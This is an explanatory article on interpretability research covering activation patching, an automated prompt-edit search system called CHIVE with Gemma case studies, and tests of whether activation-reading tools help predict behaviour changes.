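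A narrower experiment would patch only the last prompt token, then let the model reason freely many times. A change in the call rate would show that the state before the reasoning affects the action. The analyst could then copy the reasoning from the patched runs into unpatched runs to see how much of that effect passes through the text.

### Searching for an edit that changes the behaviour

All these experiments began with a contrast the researchers chose, such as a hint or a missing explanation. When a model does something unexpected in a real conversation, researchers may not know which part of the prompt to change. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that searches for the contrast automatically.

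CHIVE samples 30 responses to each prompt, and a second language model looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. The second model writes a yes-or-no question to identify the behaviour, and this question stays the same for the rest of the investigation. An agent then tests about 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, sampling another 30 responses for each. A language model judges how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. Comparing rates over many responses accounts for chance, and differences in wording don't affect the rates because any response that shows the behaviour counts.

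In one investigation, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so inputs of 10 and 2 give numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it.

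In another investigation, a user asked Gemma what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, but didn't name a channel. Gemma called a tool with the channel argument "xqc", the name of a famous streamer. The prompt also contained "xqc" as the default for a different tool, and changing that default eliminated the behaviour, so the value did not come from the model's general knowledge alone, as it might seem. Editing only the user's request, as in the city examples, would not have revealed this source.

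Most of the prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, and about 9% came from datasets with tools or system prompts. For Gemma, 4,714 prompts led to 1,408 investigations and 4,433 claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed the rate by at most 15. They then removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once or results that didn't reproduce, and balanced the number of true and false claims, which left 1,294 claims. Each investigation cost about $1.90 in fees for the language model that ran it.

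### Predicting the effect from activations

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test tools that read a model's internal states. A language model was given the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also use one of three tools: an activation oracle, which answers questions about internal states; a natural-language autoencoder, which describes them in words; or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks them into labelled features. The table gives the predictors' scores for Gemma. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

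| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors. The tools usually detected the edited feature and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. In the Twitch case, its descriptions mentioned famous streamers, which led the predictor to the wrong conclusion. A predictor given only the conversation noticed that "xqc" appeared as a default.

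These results aren't evidence against activation patching, because Karvonen and colleagues excluded it. Patching changes the model's computation, so a predictor that used it would be running something close to the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. The filters keep behaviours with clear causes in the prompt, which may favour a predictor that only reads the conversation, but the result was the same on the unfiltered claims.

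### From an edit to a mechanism

An edit found by CHIVE produces a counterfactual prompt with a known effect on the behaviour, so that prompt is a candidate baseline for patching. Karvonen and colleagues say that their explanations describe behaviour, not internal computation. In the code example, Gemma might skip the arithmetic and guess from the parameter names, work out the right range and then override it, or recall a common function that does return numbers between a minimum and a maximum. Renaming the parameters would remove the error in all three cases.

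Patching could help separate these possibilities, but the analyst needs a specific position in the response at which to measure its effect. The analyst could write a shared opening for the response, such as "With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to", and compare the logits of the first tokens of "9" and "11". The opening must not mention the parameter names, since these differ between the prompts. If each old and new name takes one token, the two versions of the code will line up token by token. The analyst could then patch the states at the names, at the multiplication and just before the answer.

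The other edits would be useful checks. The error persists with "upper" and "lower", so if the important states represent a range rather than the particular words "max" and "min", patching from that version should leave the error in place. Patching from "multiplier" and "offset" should remove the error, as patching from "a" and "b" does. If the two patches worked through different components, the result for "a" and "b" would partly reflect the choice of replacement names.

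Karvonen and colleagues note in Anthropic's summary of the work that it is often difficult to design a counterfactual that isolates the suspected cause. Replacing a whole instruction may produce a strong behavioural result, but it may also change most of the model's internal states, which makes it a poor baseline for patching. A smaller edit with a weaker effect may locate the mechanism more precisely.

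Language models can also design the prompt pairs for patching. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, 2026) gave an agent the components of six published circuits and let it choose experiments to work out what each component does. A simpler system received a fixed set of results, including patches from ten randomly chosen counterfactual prompts. The two systems matched the published explanations about equally well. However, the underlying model had memorised at least one of those explanations and could guess others from superficial clues. The circuits also came from short tasks such as completing a name, where even a random prompt from the dataset is a reasonable counterfactual. A random prompt is much less likely to be a reasonable counterfactual for a long conversation with dozens of possible causes.
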